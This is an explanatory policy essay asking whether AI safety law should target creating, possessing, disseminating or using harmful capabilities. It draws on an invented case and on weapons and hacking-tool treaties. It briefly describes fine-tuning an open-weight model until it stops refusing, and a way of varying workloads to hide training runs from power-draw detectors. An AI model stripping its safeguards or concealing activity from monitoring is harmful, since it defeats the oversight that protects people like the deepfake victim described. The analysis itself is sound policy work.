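# Should AI safety rules target the creation of harmful capabilities or their dissemination?

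## The things and the acts a rule can reach

AI safety rules are laws and regulations that aim to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Like older laws on guns, poisons or forged banknotes, they can forbid people to make a dangerous thing, keep it, pass it on or use it. The act a lawmaker chooses to regulate is the rule's control point. The dangerous thing is less obvious with AI than with a forged banknote. It may be a picture, an altered model, or a file of numbers that does nothing until somebody runs it, and different people usually control each.

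### One model, followed to the end

Larch, an invented company, trains a model that writes text and makes pictures. Training means running the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time, so that its output comes closer to the target. The final numbers are the model weights. Anyone who has the weights, the model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) and enough computing power can run the model. Larch adds safeguards, which are measures in the model or around it to stop harmful use. The model refuses to make sexual pictures of real people, and a separate filter checks each picture. Larch then puts the weights on a public website.

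Dana, a hobbyist who has never dealt with Larch, downloads the file, leaves out the filter and trains the model a little further until it stops refusing. The resulting model is called a fine-tune, and making one usually costs a small fraction of what the original did. She posts it under a new name. A collector of such models compresses it to fit on a home computer and posts the smaller copy on another site. Colin downloads that copy, makes a sexual picture of his colleague Ruth, keeps it for a week and sends it to an office group chat. Somebody in the chat later uses the picture to threaten her.

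The story contains three objects: the weights, the fine-tune and the output. People can create, possess, disseminate or use each of them. Possessing an object means holding a copy, even if the holder never uses it. Disseminating it means publishing, selling, hosting, exporting or giving access to it.

| | Creation | Possession | Dissemination | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Larch trains the model | Larch and every downloader hold the file | Larch publishes the file | Anyone runs the original model |
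| Fine-tune | Dana trains it further | Dana, the collector and Colin hold copies | Dana and the collector post it | Colin runs it |
| Output | Colin generates the picture | Colin keeps it for a week | Colin sends it to the chat | Someone threatens Ruth with it |

Colin appears twice because generating a picture both uses the fine-tune and creates the output. A ban on using models to make such pictures and a ban on making such pictures would therefore both cover that act. Dana creates and disseminates a fine-tune but never generates a picture of anyone, so a rule about outputs does not apply to her unless it also covers people who help make them.

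Collectors like the one in the story exist. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards, found that the people who modify models and the people who repackage them are mostly different. Only about a quarter of the modifiers also redistribute. When a platform takes down the original, copies in other formats and on other sites survive, so a rule that applies only to Dana leaves Colin's supply intact. The story also includes intermediaries, meaning the hosts, platforms, cloud companies and networks that store or carry what others made. Here they are the two model sites and the chat service.

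### What trace each act leaves

Larch's training run is the hardest act to hide. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which implies a large data centre and few possible suspects. Electricity use alone may be enough to reveal the run, because many processors repeat the same cycle of calculation in step, creating a rhythm in the building's power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector for this rhythm. With a meter taking at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator made no effort to hide them. Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the work done per cycle evaded the detector, concealing training in up to 73% of five-minute observations.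 Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. The power data were simulated, so these figures show that the method can work in principle, but detection could be harder at a real site with messier loads.

Dana's training run has no such signature. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (Howard, 2024) describes a fine-tune of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that took about 0.03% of the original training time, and estimates that a few hours on one modest computer can change any model's behaviour entirely. Dana's run could go unnoticed by anyone outside the house. Posting the result, however, creates an account record, a date and a public file that researchers can examine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes watermarks that a developer builds into the weights, and methods that reconstruct a model's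 family tree from the weights alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such techniques to fingerprints in criminal forensics, which are useful even though a determined person can get round them.

Colin's possession and his week of private use leave traces on his own machine. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed three popular programs for running models at home, searched the disk and memory afterwards, and found model files, usage logs and prompt histories in plain text. Murtuza assumed an investigator with lawful access and a suspect who had not encrypted the disk or shredded files. Police would find this evidence only once they had some other reason to take the computer. Proving that somebody no longer has a model is even harder. Developers train on many machines at once and save numerous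 intermediate copies, and according to *The Closing Window* (2026) nobody yet has a way to verify that all the weights are gone, so an order to delete them would rest largely on trust.

Sending the picture to the chat is the easiest act of all to prove. There are witnesses, a server log and a victim.

### Hosted models and published files

Larch could have offered a hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers while users send requests and never receive the weights. Instead it published an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Bengio and colleagues distinguish several levels of access between a model that no outsider can use and one published with all its data and code. At one of these levels, customers fine-tune a hosted model through the provider's service. Dana could have tried her modification that way too, but it would have run on Larch's machines,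 and Larch could have inspected her training examples and closed her account.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never recall them once people have downloaded them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, as Casper and colleagues report, people were downloading more than three million times a month. To withdraw a hosted model, the provider changes what runs on its own computers, which affects every user's next request. A downloaded model works without contacting the developer, and its owner can copy it perfectly. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US telecommunications agency, cites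 Mistral AI, which published a model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry between closed and open models as a defining feature of the whole problem.

The word "irreversible" can mislead, though, because when a platform removes a model, casual users often fail to find another copy, and spread slows. Licence terms are less effective. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes in breach of their licence. Hardware is probably a stronger limit. Colin's compressed model runs at home, but the largest models need equipment that few people own, so having the weights doesn't mean being able to run them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply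 to Open Weight Models* bases its case for a ban on users' need for a download site or a rented server, since US law can reach the companies that supply both. It concedes that offshore facilities are out of reach.

A developer can also release a model in stages. Tse and colleagues recount that vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before its developer widened access, offered it as a hosted service and finally published the weights. Even if a developer only hosts a model, someone could steal the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights up to December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the most capable attackers. Rules on publishing don't prevent theft, so rules on creating and securing the weights have to address it.

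### The legal vocabulary

Criminal law usually requires a mental element as well as an act, meaning what a person must know or intend to be guilty. Lawyers commonly rank four levels. Dana acts with purpose if she wants people to make pictures like Colin's, and with knowledge if she is practically certain that they will. She is reckless if she sees the risk and goes ahead regardless, and negligent if she never thinks of it when a reasonable person would have. The level a law requires matters a great deal to Larch, which can be all but certain that somebody among a million downloaders will misuse the model but has never heard of Colin. An offence of "knowingly" enabling misuse might or might not cover Larch, depending on whether it is enough to know that someone will misuse the model or the law requires knowing who.

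Under strict liability, the prosecutor must prove the act but not any state of mind. Legislatures mostly reserve strict liability for regulatory offences such as selling contaminated food, where the seller is well placed to prevent the harm.

Rules also differ in timing. Under a licensing system, the act is unlawful until an official approves it, so Larch would submit its test results and wait. Under punishment after the act, Larch can publish when it likes but may be punished afterwards. Licensing makes most sense where the harm is irreversible, but it delays every applicant, including the great majority who would have hurt no one. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that societies mostly find and punish crimes instead of pre-empting them, with exceptions such as the controls on ingredients for chemical weapons.

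Civil liability lets an injured person sue for compensation under a lower standard of proof than criminal courts require. Ruth's claim against Colin is simple. To win against Dana or Larch, she would have to show that they owed her a duty and that their conduct caused her injury, even though someone else deliberately committed the wrong. A statute can settle who pays. One proposal for SB 1047, a California AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have freed the original developer from responsibility once someone modifying the model had used more than 25% of the computing that went into the original. Howard points out that, under this rule, the makers of Qwen 2 would have been responsible for a fine-tune that reversed their model's political answers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) instead points to the European Union's product liability directive as a way to hold those who deploy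 a modified model responsible.

In free-speech law, a prior restraint is a legal bar on publishing something before it appears, rather than a punishment afterwards. American courts presume such bars unconstitutional. Requiring a licence to publish is therefore open to a constitutional objection that may not apply to requiring a licence to train a model.

The other idea is the level of review, which is how closely a court examines a US law challenged under the First Amendment. The court chooses the level first, and that choice often settles the case. Strict scrutiny applies to laws that single out speech for its content. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, which generally means that no less restrictive rule would serve that interest. Most laws fail this test. In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a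 town's sign code because it set different limits for political signs and for signs directing people to an event.

Intermediate scrutiny applies to laws that burden speech while pursuing some other aim. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than that interest requires, though it need not be the least restrictive option. In *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government's interest in a working draft system did not depend on his message. By the same logic, a ban on fine-tunes that mock politicians would invite strict scrutiny, while a duty to secure the most capable weights would arguably receive intermediate scrutiny, if weights are speech at all. Laws that burden no speech need only a rational connection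 to a legitimate purpose.

### What each control point stops, and whom it burdens

Almost every act in Larch's story could also be done for a legitimate purpose. Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, in which nearly any measure against bad uses also hinders good ones. They think a lawmaker should estimate how much harm the misuses do compared with the value of the legitimate uses, and how precisely the measure targets the misuses without hindering the legitimate uses. Early controls tend to be less precise, because the person subject to them is far from the harm and nobody yet knows what the model's users will want.

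A ban on training Larch's model would have protected Ruth from this picture, but it would also have denied everyone else the model. A ban on publishing the model would still allow a hosted service, but it would exclude the hospital that cannot send patient records to another company's servers, and researchers who need to look inside the model. Fine-tuning is ordinary work. In the data behind *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some of that work removes restrictions for good reasons. The original Qwen 2 responded to questions about the detention of Uyghurs with Chinese government positions, and the fine-tuned version that Howard describes answered them. A possession offence could catch a researcher who keeps Dana's model to study it, and enforcing the offence would mean searching private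 computers. A ban on making or sending the picture would burden almost no innocent people, but it would protect Ruth only if the prospect of punishment deterred Colin or a platform stopped the picture in time.

People who accept all of this still disagree about where to act. Howard argues that weights are lists of numbers which harm no one until somebody builds them into a working system, so the law should regulate deployment and not release. That suits a company with an address and a product, but it badly fits someone like Colin, who runs his model on a laptop in a bedroom. *The Closing Window* argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining use, so the time to act on a catastrophically dangerous model is before it exists. *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues for controlling the computing power behind both training and use, because limits on distribution don't stop people from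 altering and running models out of sight. This is plausible for a model that needs a data centre, but there is very little computing power to control when a home computer can make the picture.

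## How to compare the possible points of control

Disagreements like these mix the question of whether a rule at a given control point would work with the question of whether it would be fair to the people it covers. The answers can differ. For example, regulators could probably enforce a ban on training models like Larch's, but it would be hard to justify. It is easy to justify a ban on making pictures like Colin's, though police would rarely catch anyone who kept the picture private.

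### Whether a rule would work

A rule is easier to enforce when few people can perform the act it covers. An agency can inspect five companies but not five million laptops. The act also has to be visible without searching private property, and the person responsible has to be identifiable, locatable and have something to lose in a country whose courts will act. Someone who posts a fine-tuned model from abroad under a pseudonym does so publicly but may still be beyond the reach of the law.

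In that case the law can make someone else liable. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. Related rules make accountants and lawyers liable for their clients' frauds. Dana needs a site to host her model, and the site is a known company with a legal department. Making the site liable avoids the need to reach Dana, but only if the site can recognise a harmful fine-tune at reasonable cost and Dana can't simply move to another one. Site liability can't stop Colin once he has the file, because he no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

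Gatekeepers also tend to block too much. A hosting site gains almost nothing from any single model and could lose a great deal by keeping the wrong one, so it has a strong incentive to delete doubtful cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2012), an American digital-rights group, argues that the threat of liability leads intermediaries to block lawful material and host less user-made content. *The New Gatekeepers* warns that under a badly designed scheme, companies that inspect and punish others on the state's behalf may be unaccountable for how they do it. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* views the American record more favorably, crediting intermediaries with letting lawmakers curb the worst online harms through light regulation. Much probably depends on what the site is required to do. Removing a particular file after a complaint takes much less guesswork than screening every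 upload, and statutes that exempt intermediaries from liability often distinguish between these two duties.

Whether the act can be undone affects when the law should intervene. A regulator can often wait for evidence of harm before acting on a hosted model, but with published weights, acting then will usually be too late. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) compares lawsuits after the event with safety requirements in advance on four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for all the harm, whether they would ever be sued, and what each system costs to run. Larch knows its own model better than any official does, which favours lawsuits. But Larch could not pay for an epidemic that somebody started with the model's help, and Dana might never be sued, both of which favour requirements in advance.

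*A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that it is generally best to use both liability and regulation, because neither works well alone. Regulators lack information, and people who might escape paying damages have less reason to fear a lawsuit. This reasoning weighs total harm against total cost and ignores whether the person who pays deserves to. It may be enough to justify a safety standard or an award of damages, but it isn't enough to justify a prison sentence.

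The remaining practical test is how soon a substitute appears. If another developer releases an equally capable model in April, a ban that stopped Larch in March delayed the capability by a month. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for whether an attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by working it out or getting it from other attackers. The most capable attackers don't need the publication and the least capable can't use it, so it most helps those in between, in what they call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. Who falls in that zone depends on what the developer publishes. A paper helps experts who fell just short of the insight, code helps people who could not have written it, and weights help people who could not afford the training run.

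In 2019 two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, a text-writing model whose larger versions OpenAI had not yet released for fear of misuse. They wanted to show that holding back a model was futile. They showed that trained researchers could rebuild it, but not that a fraudster without their skills or computing power could. Lawmakers have to consider all likely wrongdoers, including the less capable ones.

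Developers often defend a release by saying that a competitor would soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe give this argument no weight, because if every developer reasoned that way, all would publish. They say each developer should ask what decision it would want the whole field to make. That is good advice for a profession setting its own norms, but a national legislature cannot bind the whole field, so it has to take into account the models that foreign developers will publish regardless. *Responsibility follows control* (2026), an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, would let a government block a release only on clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access to another country or channel.

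*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restriction can make matters worse by driving people from services that can be audited to ones that can't. It cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research firm, in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisation prohibited. The survey suggests that people evade bans, but showing that bans increase unsupervised use would require a comparison with organisations that had no bans.

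### Whether a rule would be fair

Many rules on creation and possession punish people who have not hurt anyone yet. Husak (1995), in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses*, proposes five conditions for such offences. One is that causing the risked harm on purpose must itself be a crime. A ban on models fine-tuned to mock politicians would fail this condition, because mocking a politician is lawful. Another is that the offender should bear a high degree of blame for the eventual harm, preferably by intending it. Husak is unsure whether a gun dealer who merely knows or suspects what a customer will do is blameworthy enough.

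The conduct must also actually raise the risk. Establishing this may take data, and a defendant should be free to show that her conduct did not raise it. The conduct must also be close to the harm. Getting drunk in a bar makes drunk driving more likely, but many drinkers take a taxi home, and punishing everyone who gets drunk in a bar would treat them as incapable of that choice. Finally, and more tentatively, Husak would excuse people who abandon the plan, or who take an illegal weapon only to destroy it or hand it to the police.

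An offence of possessing Dana's fine-tune looks weak by these standards. When Colin downloads it, he is still several choices away from harming Ruth, and a researcher who only studies it will never harm her. These objections don't apply to an offence of sending the picture, because that act itself harms Ruth.

However, Husak's conditions take little account of the size of the harm. If one copy of a model could help someone start an epidemic, it seems reckless to wait until a prosecutor can prove what its holder intends. Husak accepts that illegally possessing radioactive material is harmful whatever the holder does with it. But model weights do nothing until someone runs them, so an exception for models that could enable a catastrophe would have to rest on the size of the risk alone.

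New York's legislature has relied heavily on possession offences. Dubber (2001), in *Policing Possession*, reports that the state's law contained at least 153 of them, and that they accounted for one in five of the prison and jail sentences its courts imposed in 1998. Dubber argues that possession had replaced vagrancy as the charge police use to sweep up people they regard as undesirable, because it is easy to detect and prove and carries much heavier penalties. The comparison with AI is imperfect because an officer can find a gun by patting down a coat but can't find a model on a locked laptop that way. Prosecutors would therefore probably use a model-possession offence mainly as an extra charge against people already under suspicion.

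A more basic complaint is that possession isn't an act, and that criminal law should punish only what people do or fail to do. Yaffe's *In Defense of Criminal Possession* argues that possession offences typically punish the failure to get rid of the thing. This answers the complaint, but a person who failed to delete a file may still not deserve prison. Narrower offences are easier to defend. A legislature can require proof that the holder meant to use the model for a crime, or it can punish a company that neglects to secure dangerous weights against theft.

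Even a rule that punishes only guilty people may do too much harm to research, defence or speech. The harm to defence varies widely between fields. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing a software flaw often improves security, because the vendor can usually write a repair within weeks and send it to every user automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system. AI misuse often exploits habits that are even harder to change. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't easily stop trusting familiar voices. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does net harm to security more often in AI than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific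 progress and economic growth, so their conclusion is only part of a case for restriction.

Supporters of publication reply that defenders need the model in order to recognise its output. This was one reason the Grover team released its 2019 model, which wrote fake news so that researchers could study the threat. But an attacker can run each article through the detector and use only those that pass. The Grover team found that such articles were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often large platforms such as Facebook, which could have developed the same knowledge themselves, though a school or a small charity could not.

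*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) provides the standard vocabulary for the costs of openness and secrecy in general. It defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Colin's picture of Ruth falls outside the definition because it is fake. The genetic sequence of a lethal virus is a data hazard. An idea hazard needs no such detail. For example, merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known facts are dangerous, so a government that publishes a list of banned models may show people who want to cause harm which models to look for.

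These distinctions affect whether rules should target creation or dissemination. A ban on publishing weights keeps the data from spreading, but once Larch has demonstrated what its model can do, rivals know what to aim for. Bostrom similarly argues that a country far ahead of its enemies in military research may be safer if it slows down, because its inventions will eventually leak. A government can slow research by funding less of it, without censoring anyone.

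Bostrom does not conclude that governments should suppress more information. Clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Secrecy has often served the insiders who control it, and ignorance is often more dangerous than knowledge. He suggests that the best argument for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry may be that norms of truthfulness are fragile and each convenient exception puts them at risk.

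### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a law forbids anyone to release a certain kind of model, and each developer able to build one complies with probability 0.98, independently of the others. If there are n such developers, the chance that none of them releases one is 0.98ⁿ.

| Capable developers | Chance that nobody releases | Expected number of releases | Compliance needed from each for a 90% chance that nobody releases |
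|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 97.9% |
| 50 | 0.36 | 1 | 99.8% |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 10 | 99.98% |

With 500 developers, the rule looks hopeless only if a single release does all the damage. That could be true of a model that helps people make a biological weapon. It is less true of fine-tunes like Dana's, where the harm grows with the number in circulation and how easily people find them. If half of the 500 developers would have released a fine-tune had there been no rule, the rule cuts the expected number of releases from 250 to 10, which is a large success.

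The chance that nobody releases also depends on whether developers decide independently. If they all follow the same government's lead, so that either all comply or none does, that chance is 98% however many there are. If 49 of 50 developers always comply and one never does, average compliance is still 98%, but the chance that nobody releases is zero. A regulator would learn more by identifying the developer least likely to comply than by measuring the average.

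The chance that every developer complies also falls over time. If each developer has a 0.98 chance of complying for a year, the chance that five developers all comply for ten years is only 0.36, the same as for fifty developers over one year. The average wait for the first release is about ten years with 5 developers, one year with 50 and five weeks with 500. Five weeks may be long enough to repair a software flaw, but not to change how people recognise a voice on the telephone. The number of capable developers will grow if training gets cheaper, so a rule that works at first may no longer work by its fifth year.

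Suppose a ban on possession covers a fine-tuned model held by 10,000 people, 200 of whom would use it to hurt someone, and police detect 2% of holders and remove their copies. If the ban deters nobody, police remove copies from 200 people, about four of whom are dangerous, and 9,800 people keep theirs. If the ban instead persuades 40% of holders to delete the model, 6,000 remain and police find 120 of them. The number of holders then falls by 41%, almost entirely because people deleted their own copies.

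The ban may mostly deter harmless people, though. Suppose it persuades 40% of the harmless holders to delete the model but only 5% of the dangerous ones. Then 3,920 harmless people delete it and ten dangerous people do. After the police find 2% of the remaining holders, the total number of holders has fallen by about 40%, but the number of dangerous holders has fallen only from 200 to 186, or 7%. If the dangerous holders had obeyed at the same rate as the harmless ones, about 118 would remain. The case for the ban therefore depends on how the dangerous minority responds, which is hard to measure because people who hide a model don't report it in surveys. The calculation also assumes that nobody who loses a copy downloads another, which is realistic only if somebody has cut off the supply.

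Tougher penalties might deter more holders, but Shavell's two problems, escape and inability to pay, limit what a fine can do. A holder who values the model at $500, has a 2% chance of getting caught, and weighs only costs and benefits will give it up only if the fine exceeds $25,000. Someone with $5,000 to lose faces an expected loss of at most $100, well below the model's $500 value. The legislature could threaten prison instead, but that would mean imprisoning mostly harmless people. Or it could raise the detection rate to 10%, which would reduce the necessary fine to $5,000 but require police to search many more private computers.

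## Laws against making and possessing dangerous things

A model is a file, so finding a forbidden one means searching private computers. Inspectors looking for a drum of nerve agent or a few kilograms of plutonium can instead visit the small number of buildings that might hold it, weigh what they find and seal the door. Governments have banned making and holding such materials for half a century, with mixed success. Since 2001, many have also banned making or obtaining certain computer programs, and these bans are the closest existing parallel to a ban on models.

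| Regime | Acts covered | Purpose or mental element | Main exceptions | How breaches come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | States developing, producing, acquiring, keeping or transferring germ weapons | No peaceful reason for the type and quantity | Medicine, vaccines, defence | Defectors, spies, accidents |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | The same acts for chemical weapons, plus use | Holding a toxic chemical for a purpose the treaty forbids | Industry, research, protection, policing | Declarations and inspections |
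| US select-agent rules (2002) | Possessing, using or transferring listed germs and toxins without registering | Knowing possession, with no harmful intent needed | Small amounts of toxin; diagnostic samples soon destroyed or handed over | Inspections, inventories, reports of loss |
| Nuclear safeguards (from 1970 under the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | States without nuclear weapons diverting material to make them | None, because inspectors count material | The five recognised nuclear powers | Accounts, seals, cameras, samples |
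| Hacking-tool offences (from 2001) | Making, obtaining, supplying and sometimes possessing | Usually intent that someone commit a computer crime | Authorised security testing | Mostly an attack that police investigate |

### Germs and the purpose test

*Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office, explains that the 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The 1972 Convention extended the ban to making and keeping them. Article I, in the text published by the American security organisation NTI, covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It contains no list of forbidden germs, so it applies even to organisms that nobody has yet discovered or built. A laboratory may grow a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a factory may not grow tonnes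 of it, because no vaccine needs that much.

The drawback is that an inspector has to judge what the germs are for. In the late 1990s, a US defence agency built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from parts bought on the open market, to test whether terrorists could do the same unnoticed. The agency made only a harmless stand-in for anthrax, and the government called the project defensive, but any other country could say the same of a similar plant.

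The Soviet Union broke the Convention almost from the start. It employed tens of thousands of people on its biological weapons programme and ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made vaccines and drugs. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a breach but had no right to inspect the plant, and the Convention's remedy was a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Scientists who then visited the city found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant on the same day.

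Even a large germ weapons programme can stay hidden, because a weapons plant uses much the same fermenters and staff as a vaccine plant. Inspectors also can't rely on counting stocks, since a speck of anthrax can grow into tonnes. From 1995 the Ad Hoc Group, a committee of member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), drafted a protocol for declarations and visits. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Nobody has tried routine inspection, so germ weapons may be easier to police than they look. The ban has probably still had some effect. Governments that once boasted of such weapons now deny having them, and a programme that must stay secret is harder to staff and test.

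### Counting chemicals and plutonium

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar purpose test, but its drafters added lists and inspectors. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest list, which includes nerve agents such as sarin. Companies that handle large quantities of the other listed chemicals must declare them, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects their plants. By July 2023, under OPCW supervision, members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

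Inspectors have had less success finding weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that its forces dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that the country might have more than 100 further suspect sites. Syrian forces also attacked with chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists of controlled chemicals because water companies and factories use so much of it. Any member may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspect site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years.

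Nuclear safeguards go furthest towards watching the material itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks each plant's books with a sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Plutonium does not multiply, so apart from slow radioactive decay, the amount entering a plant should equal the amount that leaves or remains there. At large plants, measurement error can hide a theft. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the overall error has a standard deviation of 1%, that is 80 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a first bomb. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of noticing a theft and only a 5% chance of a false alarm, the missing amount must be about 3.3 standard deviations, or 260 kg, which is enough for more than thirty bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, seals and unannounced visits. Plants that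 handle sealed fuel rods are much easier to check because inspectors can count the rods.

Safeguards have failed when a government hid a second programme. Iraq did so in the 1980s, close to facilities that inspectors were visiting, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement giving its inspectors wider access. Detecting a violation also does not guarantee that it will be stopped. In 1992 the IAEA's samples showed that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had admitted, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

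Designs are harder to contain than plutonium. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold Libya centrifuge parts and a bomb design. In 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying some of the parts. Investigators later found digital weapon designs on computers in Switzerland and could not be sure who else had copies. The IAEA's stock accounting cannot detect this kind of theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

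### From transfer to possession

American law on dangerous germs shows the benefit of regulating possession as well as transfer. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by post, using the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Possessing the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying to the supplier. Congress responded in 1996 by regulating transfers of the most dangerous germs and toxins, called select agents. Laboratories that already had select agents and did not transfer them still did not have to tell the government.

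In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax that killed five people, and investigators had no complete list of the laboratories that held the bacterium. Congress then required anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent to register. The FBI vets each person with access. Officials inspect the laboratories, which must keep inventories and report any theft, loss or release. Prosecutors need only prove that an unregistered holder knew what he had, not that he meant any harm. Critics of possession offences, such as Husak, find this feature the hardest to justify. The defence in this case is that registering is a modest demand and a laboratory can easily find out that it has to.

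The rules did not remove the risk from insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist authorized to handle anthrax, sent the 2001 anthrax letters, although he died before any trial. Institutions also did not always know what they had. In 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox, about sixty years old, in a storeroom on a government campus in Maryland. Nobody has repeated the anthrax attack in the United States, but such attacks were very rare before 2001 too, so their absence is weak evidence that registration works.

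Ricin, a toxin on the same list, is harder to control because it comes from castor beans, an ordinary garden seed. In 2013 two people separately mailed letters containing ricin to President Obama. The Mississippi sender framed another man, whom the FBI arrested first. The Texas sender came under suspicion after she told the authorities that her husband was responsible. Neither sender needed a registered laboratory, so the possession rule added little beyond another possible charge.

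### Programs as forbidden tools

Hacking tools are programs for breaking into computers or disrupting them. Making them requires no rare ingredient, and people can copy them as easily as model weights. Security testers also need them. Companies hire these testers to find out whether criminals could break into their networks, and the testers run many of the same programs that criminals would.

Article 6 of the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires members to outlaw making, selling, obtaining for use, importing or distributing a program designed or adapted primarily for computer crime, if the person intends it to be used for such a crime. It also covers possession with the same intent, though a country may require the person to hold a minimum number of items. The article expressly excludes authorised testing. The drafters chose the word "primarily" as a compromise.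 They considered covering only programs with no lawful use, but feared that prosecutors could never prove that a program had none. They also rejected covering every program that a criminal might use, which would have made guilt depend on intent alone.

Article 6 also lets a country opt out of all of this except the duty to outlaw selling or distributing passwords and similar access codes. Governments that disagreed about making and possessing tools could still agree on a minimum rule against dissemination, at least for items whose harmful use is obvious.

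British law is stricter about supplying hacking tools than about making them. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, whose current text appears in *Computer misuse offences*, someone who makes or adapts a tool is guilty only if he intends it to be used for a computer crime, while someone who supplies one is guilty even if he only believes that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years either way. The official notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* (2006), which added the section, show that the offence of obtaining a tool originally applied only to people who planned to pass it on. Parliament later extended it to people who meant to use the tool themselves. Having a tool is still not an offence in itself, according to *Computer Misuse Act*, the CPS's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

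The Act does not define "likely", which matters for anything people can download. Suppose each of 300 downloaders has a 1% chance of committing a crime with a program. Any given copy will probably do no harm, but the chance that at least one downloader misuses it is 95%. Under the guidance, prosecutors should look at what the program does, how widely people use it for lawful purposes, and whether the supplier sent it to a vetted list of professionals or posted it openly. Suspecting misuse is not enough for guilt. Dana's fine-tune makes pictures, so section 3A does not apply to it. If it wrote programs for breaking into computers, posting it to the world could expose her to this offence even if she hoped nobody would misuse it.

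Prosecutors seem to use such offences mostly after an attack. The CPS cites Lewys Martin, who pleaded guilty under section 3A and to three other offences over attacks on the websites of two universities and a police force. It also cites a teenager whose program for overwhelming websites was used in 1.7 million attacks, many of them by paying customers. Police could investigate both cases through the victims and their logs, but would have neither for a program that its maker never used or shared.

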